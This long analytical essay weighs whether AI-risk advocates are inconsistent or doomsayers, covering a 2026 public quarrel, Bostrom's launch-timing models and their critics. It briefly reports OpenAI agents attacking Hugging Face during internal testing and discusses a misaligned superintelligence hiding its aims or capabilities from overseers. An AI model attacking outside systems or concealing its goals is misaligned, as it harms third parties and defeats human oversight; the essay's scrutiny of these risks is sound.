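# Whether those who warn about superintelligence should be the most cautious, and the charge that they are doomsayers

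## Who warns, who builds, and the two accusations

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that would far exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, at least in that broad sense. Many researchers, and several heads of the companies closest to building one, think it could end humanity. Geudens (2026) recalls in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* that in 2023 hundreds of people in the field signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority".

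People who publicly warn about superintelligence ("risk advocates") face two accusations. The first is that they are inconsistent. If they believe what they say, they should be more careful with AI than anyone else, yet some of them build it for a living. The second is that they are doomsayers who predict catastrophe without good grounds, perhaps for money or attention. Both accusations are older than 2026, but in September of that year critics made them within about two weeks of each other, largely against the same people.

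### September 2026

On the evening of September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model, mostly at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for the last four months at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. His most widely shared line was that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later the posts had more than 150 million views.

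Replies came within minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026). One came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Samuel Marks, a third Anthropic researcher, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes all three.

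Hubinger and Coxon fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones again, rather than the chatbots people use now. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reports that Hubinger called the risk from present models low, and Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction".

On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that "building it too fast is reckless" and that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He calls this pacing and says it does not mean halting. His plan ranges from outside evaluators inside each company to agreements between governments. He said of his former employee, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and paddo (2026) took the title *I Agree With Jacob* from that sentence.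 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded to the essay, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right". TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026) presents their statements alongside those of executives who disagreed.

On September 14 President Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a technology conference, and told the audience over the speakerphone that "the whole thing is a hoax" (The Indian Express). Huang then made the doomsaying charge himself in two interviews. On CBS he gave a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030 and said of the people spreading such claims that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Three days later, on Ezra Klein's podcast,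 he said of AI doomers that "their track record is literally horrible" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*).

Huang also made the other charge in that podcast interview. He said AI developers are "companies with agency" and can decline to launch a product they think is unsafe. If they really could not contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". TechSpot reported these remarks in *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, similarly argued on Fox News that labs that think their product is dangerous are free to stop, according to the Vietnamese outlet 24h in *Jensen Huang chỉ trích các CEO công nghệ cảnh báo 'tận thế'*.

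Critics who want tighter control of the industry also made the inconsistency charge. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, ran the headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. Olson (2026) titled her column *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*. So the people who ask "then why build it?" include some who think the danger is imaginary and some who think the companies understate it.

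### The terms of the dispute

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world in which people survive but never again control their future. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend.

The case for expecting danger starts from the fact that engineers train these systems instead of writing them line by line. As a result, as Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told the Los Angeles Times, "we already have very little ability to understand and control what AIs are after". A system whose aims differ a little from what its makers intended can be dangerous without hating anybody, because having more resources and not being switched off help with almost any aim. And if AI systems take over the design of their successors, capability may grow faster than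 people can check it, and people may discover a mistake only when they can no longer correct it.

People in the September quarrel use "superintelligence" to mean different things. Huang said that month that the world had already entered the age of superintelligence, but the Vietnamese article *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ* explains that he was counting task by task, with driving and protein analysis as examples. In his sense, superintelligence is here and harmless. Hubinger and Coxon are talking about something broader that does not exist yet, so Huang's observation does not address their fear.

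P(doom) is shorthand for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These estimates "range wildly", as Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* puts it, partly because people disagree and partly because they answer different questions. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years. The 10% to 20% that Klein put to Huang was an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and in Scribner's account it refers to societal collapse. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level, so his figure is conditional on their reaching it. A 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and over half of its 1,580 researchers gave that at least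 a 10% chance. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites both Christiano's estimate and the survey. Averaging these numbers or ranking the speakers by them would make little sense.

These estimates are also rough. Hinton told CNN in August that an estimate like his is a "wild guess". The numbers also change when others repeat them. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* reports that Hubinger found "somewhere around a 10% chance", but he 
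gave a minimum.

### Four groups of risk advocates

People who make either accusation speak of "the doomers" or "the people building this" as if the two groups were the same. They overlap, but less than one might think.

Campaigners work to change policy and opinion and do not train frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the institute's president. Yudkowsky also named September 8 "Coxon Day". PauseAI, a protest group, asks governments to halt the development of more powerful systems. Because these people are not building the technology, they cannot be asked why they are building it. An opponent can still ask whether how hard they campaign, and by what means, matches their alarm. The charge of doomsaying is stronger against them,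 because Yudkowsky has a record of years of warnings that critics can hold against him, and his book's title says without qualification that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence.

The best-known academics who warn about superintelligence are Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind all current systems. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers. David Krueger of the University of Montreal goes further than most executives and wants an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development". The inconsistency charge applies only to Hinton and Bengio's past work, because their research made the present systems possible and they came to the warning late. That may be a fair reproach, though changing one's mind is not inconsistency. The charge that AI companies spread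 the story to sell their products fits this group badly. Ball calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself" in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, but he needs to explain why professors outside the industry tell it too.

Among the employees who have warned about superintelligence, Hubinger and Marks have stayed in their jobs, while Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo have left. Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and put some $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause, according to Alexander. Critics have noticed the difference. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* credits Coxon with "the moral rigor to stop" and calls it "capitalist nihilism" for people like Hubinger to continue. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, also credits Coxon with leaving his shares behind.

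Coxon escaped the first accusation but not the second. Forlini found his posts vague and without proof, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". The criticism has some merit. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about the pressure to do so as the race tightened. His claim that neither company acts responsibly therefore rests much more on his judgment about the race than on any breach he witnessed. Lorenz was asking for the kind of evidence a whistleblower brings, but most of Coxon's argument does not depend on secrets.

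Both accusations apply most directly to executives of frontier developers. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and helped to found OpenAI the same year. Amodei runs Anthropic, which is preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*. Both men believe, or say they believe, the warning, yet they build the technology and stand to gain if investors take the warning as a sign of its power or if new rules hamper rivals. Amodei writes that his company's advocacy "gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", the last of these meaning that a firm shapes the rules to serve itself. In August he had rejected the doomsayer label altogether and said that his messaging was "about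 equally balanced between risks and benefits", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*.

Huang also has an interest in the outcome. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips on which developers train their models, and a slowdown could cost it a good deal. If having an interest disqualifies Amodei's warning, it also disqualifies Huang's reassurance.

### What "most cautious" could mean

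"They should be more careful than anyone else" contains at least three demands, and a person can meet any one of them while failing the others.

A developer might be cautious by waiting longest before launch. Huang has this in mind when he says a company can decline to release an unsafe product, as did Mark Zuckerberg of Meta when he pointed to his company's delay of its Muse agent over safety concerns. This kind of caution is the easiest for outsiders to see, but it is poorly suited to the danger in question. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* recounts that OpenAI was still testing its agents internally when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A later launch date would not have prevented that attack. Recursive self-improvement, too, would happen inside a laboratory before any customer saw the result.

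Another kind of caution is taking the fewest risks in one's own work, by training less capable models, containing tests better, or not taking part at all. Coxon was cautious in this sense when he resigned ("I thought I can't be part of this anymore", he said afterwards), and Huang asks the same of whole companies in his remark about shutting the labs down. By this measure anyone who has never trained a model is perfectly cautious, because it counts only a person's own contribution to the risk, not the total risk. Anthropic relied on this difference in June when it argued that slowing down could "leave everyone less safe" if it lets "the least cautious actors" catch up.

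The third kind is demanding the strictest public rules. Krueger's moratorium is near the strictest end, and Coxon is close behind, having suggested "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Altman's position is much less strict than either. Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* quotes him as saying that progress will stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

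Zuckerberg delays his own product but opposes a coordinated slowdown. Altman and Amodei ask for coordination and rules but keep training models. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* complains that the companies calling on governments to take more responsibility are often the ones arguing for a huge expansion of data centres, which amounts to saying that they ask for rules without holding back their own work. Yudkowsky and Soares have no product to delay, so their caution can only be judged by the rules they demand. A critic who says that risk advocates should be the most cautious therefore has to specify the kind of caution, because different people fall short on each.

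### The accusations as arguments

Written out in steps, the charge of inconsistency goes roughly like this:

1. The risk advocate believes that superintelligence has a substantial chance of ending humanity.
2. Anyone who believes this about a technology ought to be more cautious with it than everybody else.
3. The risk advocate is helping to build superintelligence.
4. Helping to build a technology is not the most cautious way of dealing with it.
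5. So the risk advocate does not act as his or her own belief requires.

Premise 3 is false of campaigners and most academics, so the argument applies only to executives and the employees who stay. They mostly attack premise 4. Amodei replies that if careful people abstain, humanity loses the benefits of AI or authoritarian powers end up with the technology, so abstaining only appears cautious. Coxon reports the same reasoning inside Anthropic, where people "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", and calls it a "hubristic gamble". People have argued less in public about premise 2, although the rest of the argument depends on this moral claim, and "more cautious" in it could have any of the three senses.

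Critics also draw two different conclusions from step 5. Zeteo concludes that people like Hubinger do wrong by their own standards. Others conclude that the executives cannot really believe premise 1, because nobody who believed it would carry on. This second conclusion is a separate argument, since it rejects the premise that the first relies on, and it also assumes that people reliably act on what they believe. A critic can hold either view, but not both, because that would mean blaming Amodei for ignoring a conviction he does not have.

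The doomsaying charge has more parts, and different critics supply them:

1. Risk advocates tell the public that AI may end humanity.
2. They have no good grounds for it: no science behind the numbers, no clear account of how it would happen, and a record of failed predictions.
3. They gain by saying it.
4. Saying it harms the people who hear it.
5. The public and its lawmakers should disregard groundless predictions of catastrophe, all the more when those who make them profit or when the predictions do harm.
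6. So the public and its lawmakers should disregard the risk advocates.

Huang argues for premises 2 and 4, saying that Hinton's estimate is "not grounded on science" and that such talk may scare young people away from college. GZERO Media calls the extinction scenario vague and adds premise 3 by pointing to the coming stock-market listings. David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump on AI, had made the point about motive in April, when he said that Anthropic was good at product releases and at "scaring people".

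The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2. Without it, the argument shows only that a warning can be profitable or upsetting, which is equally true of correct warnings. Premise 2 also supports less than some critics claim. If no evidence establishes that the chance is 10%, that doesn't show it is zero, and Hinton already concedes the lack of evidence by calling his figure a "wild guess". Huang's own 0% applied only to the year 2030, and he accepts that concerns about AI safety are legitimate. Premise 2 does support a demand for better reasons and for less confidence in the figures.

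Huang's two accusations do not contradict each other. He argues that if the companies cannot contain their systems, they must stop, and if they can, they should stop frightening people. But Hubinger and Coxon describe a situation that fits neither case. They think that present models pose little or no risk of extinction, and that nobody knows how to control the ones that may follow within a few years.

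## Whether high stakes call for the greatest caution

The inconsistency charge assumes that belief in the danger calls for the greatest caution, but people often accept large risks when the alternative is bad enough. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the classic argument for waiting, and in 2026 he wrote a detailed argument against waiting very long. He still believes in the danger, which his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make known. The two papers reach different answers mainly because he counts different people in each.

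### Why an enthusiast should wait

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible no matter who enjoys it, should put the safety of technological development ahead of its speed. With very advanced technology, an enormous population could live happily across the reachable part of the universe. Each year of delay means a year of those lives is never lived, which Bostrom considers an extremely large loss. Even so, a delay would lose only a small part of the future that extinction would eliminate entirely.

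The arithmetic is short. Suppose a good future would last T years and every year of it is worth the same. A delay of d years then costs about d/T of its value. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point gains 1% of the value, so waiting pays whenever it cuts the risk by more than about d/T. Take T as 1 billion years and d as 10 million. Then d/T is 1/100, and humanity could wait ten million years in exchange for a single percentage point of safety. (It is "about" d/T because a delay costs nothing in the cases where humanity would have died out anyway. If the risk starts at 10%, the exact break-even point is 0.91 percentage points.)

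Nobody is proposing to wait ten million years, and a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by only one part in a hundred million to be worthwhile. The conclusion also holds if the estimate of T is far off. If humanity had only ten thousand good years ahead of it, a ten-year delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

The people who most want what superintelligence could bring have the most reason to wait. Suppose a good future has value V and lasts T years, and waiting d years lowers the risk of losing it by r. The net gain from waiting is then roughly V × (r − d/T), which grows with V as long as r is greater than d/T. Someone who expects the end of disease and a civilisation among the stars therefore has far more to lose by being hasty than someone who expects only slightly better software.

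Eliezer Yudkowsky's career followed this line of thought fairly closely. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to bring superintelligence about sooner. At the time he assumed that a mind much cleverer than ours would also work out what is right and act accordingly. Within a few years he gave up that assumption, and the institute turned to the question of how anyone could make superintelligence safe. Its leaders now want a worldwide ban on building it. Even so, Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and Soares appear to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of a team of genetically engineered geniuses.

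The argument of *Astronomical Waste* assumes that people who do not exist yet count as much as people who do, and that a good year counts the same whenever it comes. Many people would dispute both assumptions. Economists often discount the future, and at a rate of 3% a year, a ten-year delay would lose about a quarter of the future's value instead of a hundred-millionth. A ten-year moratorium would then have to add a lot of safety to be worthwhile. Most utilitarians reject such a discount because they think a person's happiness matters just as much if it comes later.

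### The surgery comparison

In the 2026 paper Bostrom drops the assumption about future people and adopts the person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist. *Astronomical Waste* took the impersonal view, which also counts the lives of people whose existence depends on what we choose. He leaves that view for later work. When he posted the paper online, he added that this work might never get done, and that anyone who wants to know the best date all things considered would need it. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) shared the abstract in February without that warning.

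Bostrom argues that the world without superintelligence is not safe for people alive today. Some 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else is on course to die within decades. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". A superintelligence that did what its makers intended might cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

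Bostrom thinks developing superintelligence is more like having bypass surgery for severe heart disease than playing Russian roulette, to which other writers have compared it. Without surgery, the patient may live for several months, but faces a small risk of death each day, and that risk accumulates. Surgery could kill the patient, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Such a patient can reasonably accept a risk that would be mad for a healthy person, or delay surgery for a while if a better surgeon may become available.

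His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which he gets by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. If the launch goes well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching now then raises life expectancy if

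(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and that is true for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom also gives a general condition that lets the quality of life change along with its length:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. The condition follows because someone who faces a constant yearly risk m can expect to live 1/m years. Life without superintelligence is therefore worth q₀/m₀, and a launch is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and equal quality, the condition again gives a limit of 97%. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%.

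The 97% limit depends on superintelligence ending ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the limit would drop to 33%, or to 67% if those lives were also twice as good. The limit also depends on caring about the 14th century of one's life as much as about next year. Discounting future years at 3% lowers it from 97% to about 44%. That is still high, but anyone who believes that superintelligence will more likely than not kill everyone would then have to prefer never launching it to launching it now, even on purely self-interested grounds.

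### How long to wait

Few people think the only options are to build superintelligence now or never. If research makes it safer over time, the main question is when another year of waiting would do more harm than good.

A simplified example, which counts only life after the launch, shows how this works. Suppose 2.5% of people die each year of ordinary causes (1 in 40, to match the 40 remaining years) and research cuts the AI risk by a tenth of its current level each year. When the AI risk is 50%, a year of waiting lowers it by 5 percentage points. In that year 2.5% of people die and miss the launch, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss is 1.25 points and waiting is clearly worthwhile. When the AI risk is down to 20%, another year lowers it by 2 points, but the loss is 2.5% of the 80% who would have survived, which is also 2 points, so waiting no longer helps.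 At this rate, the risk takes about nine years to fall from 50% to 20%.

Bostrom's own model also counts the years people live before the launch, and its answer for this case is 9.4 years. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cover many more. These are some of the best waiting times without any discount on future years:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | AI risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
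|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are short when safety research goes very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it goes very slowly, because waiting barely lowers the risk. In the top row, the best choice is to launch at once even at a risk of 80%, and in the full table this holds at 95% too. If waiting never makes the launch safer, the only real options are to launch now or never, and in the earlier comparison launching was better at any risk below 97%. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the assumptions rather than to launch.

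Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, a 3% discount on future years lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years. Most people are also averse to gambling with their lives (few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die on the spot), and allowing for this brings the wait to 8.4 years. The answer for this case is therefore fairly stable, but the risk at launch is still about 21%, far more than people would accept when they fly.

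In another version of the model, the pause comes after general human-level AI arrives. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system instead of weaker predecessors. He therefore assumes that research would cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after arrival, then at 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. If such AI is five years away, today's risk is 50% and research lowers that risk by 5% a year in the meantime, the best pause on arrival is 1.3 years. If someone could also speed up the first stage, it would be best to skip the five years, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the burst of safety progress on arrival and its rates are both assumptions. Without the burst, there would be no special reason to hurry towards the dangerous system to study it.

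The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the simplified example, someone with ten years left faces a yearly risk of death of about 10%, and waiting is worthwhile only until the AI risk falls to 50%. For someone with sixty years left, waiting is worthwhile until the AI risk falls to about 14%. Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, and that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster. So on the person-affecting view, those who want the benefits most don't always have the most reason to wait, since a dying patient may want them more than anyone and have the best reason to hurry.

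He rejects the idea that a life is full at around seventy and further years add little, though accepting it would lengthen the wait a good deal. He argues that great age is unattractive now mostly because of illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might remove. He adds that even under present conditions, more than two thirds of hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

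Bostrom cautions that his models assume somebody can choose the launch date, when in reality nobody fully controls it. He adds that a badly handled pause could do harm, for instance by driving the work to less scrupulous developers or by becoming a permanent ban. But a treatment for ageing that did not require superintelligence would make waiting much less harmful. He concludes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

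### What the critics of the 2026 paper say

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says that Bostrom is among his greatest influences and that Bostrom's paper shocked him. His first objection is that it leaves out people who don't yet exist. Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, but his new calculation counts the far future only for existing people who live to see it. Häggström calls the passage that sets this restriction "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom answer any charge of recklessness by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström rejects that excuse because he thinks an author is responsible for choosing what to publish now and what to leave for a later time, which may never come.

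When readers raised the same objection online, Bostrom gave more or less the answer Häggström had predicted. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible overall view, and that philosophers routinely examine such parts separately. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their current populations than on people who might live in the far future. If a paper deserves blame for departing from how societies make decisions, his earlier papers about the far future deserve more of it.

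This is a fair defence of the method, but it gives the conclusion little support, because people can care most about their own generation without being indifferent to later ones. The paper's short delays depend on giving the future of humanity almost no weight. One reader proposed testing this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, that modest sacrifice lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to nearly 20 and lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

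Häggström also objects that people want more than long and pleasant lives. He writes that an ordinary person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth taking for the prospect of living to 1,000, would most likely not answer 95% or even 1%, but ask what you have been smoking. Bostrom does consider concern for others. Grandparents may want superintelligence to arrive later for their grandchildren's sake, and the young may want it earlier for their parents' sake, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. His argument covers concern for living people but not the wish for humanity to continue, which he told readers belongs in the analysis he had postponed.

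Consent is a harder problem for the surgery comparison. In a hospital the patient decides, but as several readers pointed out, a planner or a company would decide on superintelligence for everyone, healthy 20-year-olds as well as people with a year to live. Häggström thinks such a step needs the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he sees "a shockingly elitist mindset" in Bostrom's silence on the subject. The models don't resolve this, because they cover what would benefit people, not who may choose for them. A ban also raises a problem of consent, since it binds dying people who would gladly take the gamble. But it would leave them no worse off than if nobody had ever thought of superintelligence, while people killed by a launch they never agreed to would be worse off.

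The sharpest objection builds on a footnote in which Bostrom says that x could stand for the fraction of humanity that dies in a launch, instead of the chance that everybody dies. One reader turned this into an offer to kill 97% of people now so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. The offer gives the same average life expectancy as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Almost everybody would find the offer monstrous. Yet the launch is even worse to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the offer guarantees survivors who could have descendants.

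Bostrom replied that he meant the 97% to show only what would raise life expectancy, not what would be acceptable. The simple model leaves out how gains and losses are spread, which is one reason he built the others. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance. He also said the offer would leave some people with vastly more life than others, which bothers many people even when everyone had the same chance.

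The reader answered that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers, and that seems right. If the best launch still carries a risk of about 20%, the equivalent offer is to kill one person in five so that the rest can live for centuries. Bostrom's distinction between killing and letting technology advance would help a bystander who fails to stop a launch much more than it would help the people who carry it out.

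Readers also complained that death is the worst outcome in the models, although a failed launch might leave people alive in permanent servitude, and that the models give too little weight to other ways of extending life. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. In one of his scenarios, where human-level AI is already available and today's risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years at present death rates and 6.3 years if ordinary medicine has already cut them to those of a healthy 20-year-old. A person who wants to live for centuries and fears superintelligence could reasonably fund research on ageing first.

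### Whether the problem can be expected to solve itself

Both of Bostrom's papers assume that the danger is serious and that time helps. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher then at Victoria University of Wellington, questions both assumptions in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), a reply to Bostrom's 2014 book. The book urged delay until somebody had worked out how to control a superintelligence. Agar accepts that nobody knows how to do this but denies that it is a reason to delay.

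We can reasonably expect to solve some problems even when we don't yet know how. When Agar wrote, the best electric car ran 435 kilometres on one charge, and people could justifiably plan for better batteries without knowing how to build them. But it would be silly to build cages for a live Tyrannosaurus in the hope that someone will invent time travel. Agar thinks the problem of controlling superintelligence is like that of improving batteries. He argues that the solution will come from progress in AI itself, so "any delay in progress predictably delays the solution".

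Agar also thinks Bostrom proved less than he claimed. If a superintelligence set out to exterminate us, there may well be little we could do about it. But to justify a delay, Bostrom would have to show that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence with that goal. Agar thinks this is unlikely, because the ability to form plans and carry them out comes by degrees. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and could identify Christchurch as a city in New Zealand, but it couldn't plan a visit there. Agar expects the first machines that act on their own to be clumsy in this way. People will notice when such a machine has bad aims and will have many chances to correct it, much as parents correct a child. Later, he expects, there will be many AI systems to keep one another in check. He considers the remaining risk small and worth taking for the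 benefits, like the slightly higher chance of a heart attack during a morning jog.

Parts of Agar's argument have held up. AI agents arrived gradually, and when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests in July 2026, humanity survived and could learn from it. Agar could fairly call that one of his second chances. But he imagined programmers who "rewrite any offending lines of code", and a trained system's aims are not written in lines of code. Second chances also depend on people noticing bad aims while the system is still weak. Häggström cites growing evidence that present systems are beginning to recognise their situation, and he warns that a misaligned superintelligence could use this ability to hide its aims or its intelligence.

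The battery comparison also breaks down over timing. A better battery that comes five years late leaves some charging stations idle, but a way to control superintelligence may be useless if it comes five years after superintelligence. Agar therefore needs a reason to expect the solution first. The gradual arrival of clumsy agents provides one only if the last steps to superintelligence are also gradual, which Hubinger and Coxon doubt because they fear recursive self-improvement.

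His claim that safety comes from progress still deserves an answer, because it would undercut even *Astronomical Waste*. In that paper, the value of waiting depends on how much it lowers the risk. If all safety comes from building more capable systems, a halt doesn't lower the risk at all, however high it is. Bostrom holds a milder form of the same idea when he expects a burst of safety research at the end. Anyone who asks for delay therefore has to say what people would do with the time.

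### The premises that carry the demand

The rule in the simplified example holds on both moral views: waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the fall in AI risk outweighs the harm from the delay. On the person-affecting view, that harm is the death of 2.5% of living people each year. On the impersonal view, new people take their place, and the main harm is the chance that something other than AI, such as a war or an engineered disease, wipes out humanity during the wait. If this chance is 0.1% a year (an illustrative figure) and the AI risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk is down to about 1%. Starting from 50%, this takes about 37 years instead of nine.

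So even the impersonal view does not require waiting until no risk is left. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed the dangers of superintelligence against the other dangers it could protect us from, and found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who want to survive should accept even more risk. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer, because it may persuade such actors to launch sooner.

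Suppose someone who warns about superintelligence puts the risk of a launch at 10%. On the impersonal view, with the same illustrative rates, that person should want to wait about 22 more years. On the person-affecting view, 10% is already low enough that waiting is not worthwhile, so the person can consistently favour launching now. But if research were halving the risk every year, it would be better to wait a year or two even on the person-affecting view.

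Believing that superintelligence may end humanity is therefore not enough to commit someone to the greatest caution. The person must also care about future generations, which makes the largest difference, lowering the acceptable risk in these examples from about 20% to about 1%. They must believe that waiting makes a launch safer, because otherwise the choice is between now and never, whether or not they care about future generations. And they must believe that the wait would not bring too many dangers of its own.

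Many risk advocates have already accepted the premise about future people. Anyone who says that extinction would be worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also end humanity's future, is taking the impersonal view and cannot then rely on the short delays in Bostrom's 2026 paper. That view gives them a reason to want the whole world to go slower. It is less clear whether it also gives one developer a reason to stop, because its rivals might carry on.

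## Whether a careful developer should build at all

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared advanced AI and still set out to build it. They argued that others would build it if they didn't, a claim known as replaceability. They also argued that a careful developer at the frontier could lower the total risk through its research, example and influence on the rules.

### How the founders put it

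On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had considered whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn roughly what a start-up pays.

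OpenAI's founders planned from the start to influence the rules. That June, Altman suggested holding back a public letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, then releasing it with a message about "what sort of constraints the world needs". He expected more people to support it by then. Musk answered "Agree on all", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. In November, Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", in an email that OpenAI later published. Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped to "enter the field as a neutral group" and to turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", according to *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*.

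Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives this reason for building: "we believe it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems". Large models behave differently from small ones, sometimes in ways that nobody predicted, and the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge their answers more easily. Anthropic also expects that if large models are very dangerous, only people with access to them will be able to prove it.

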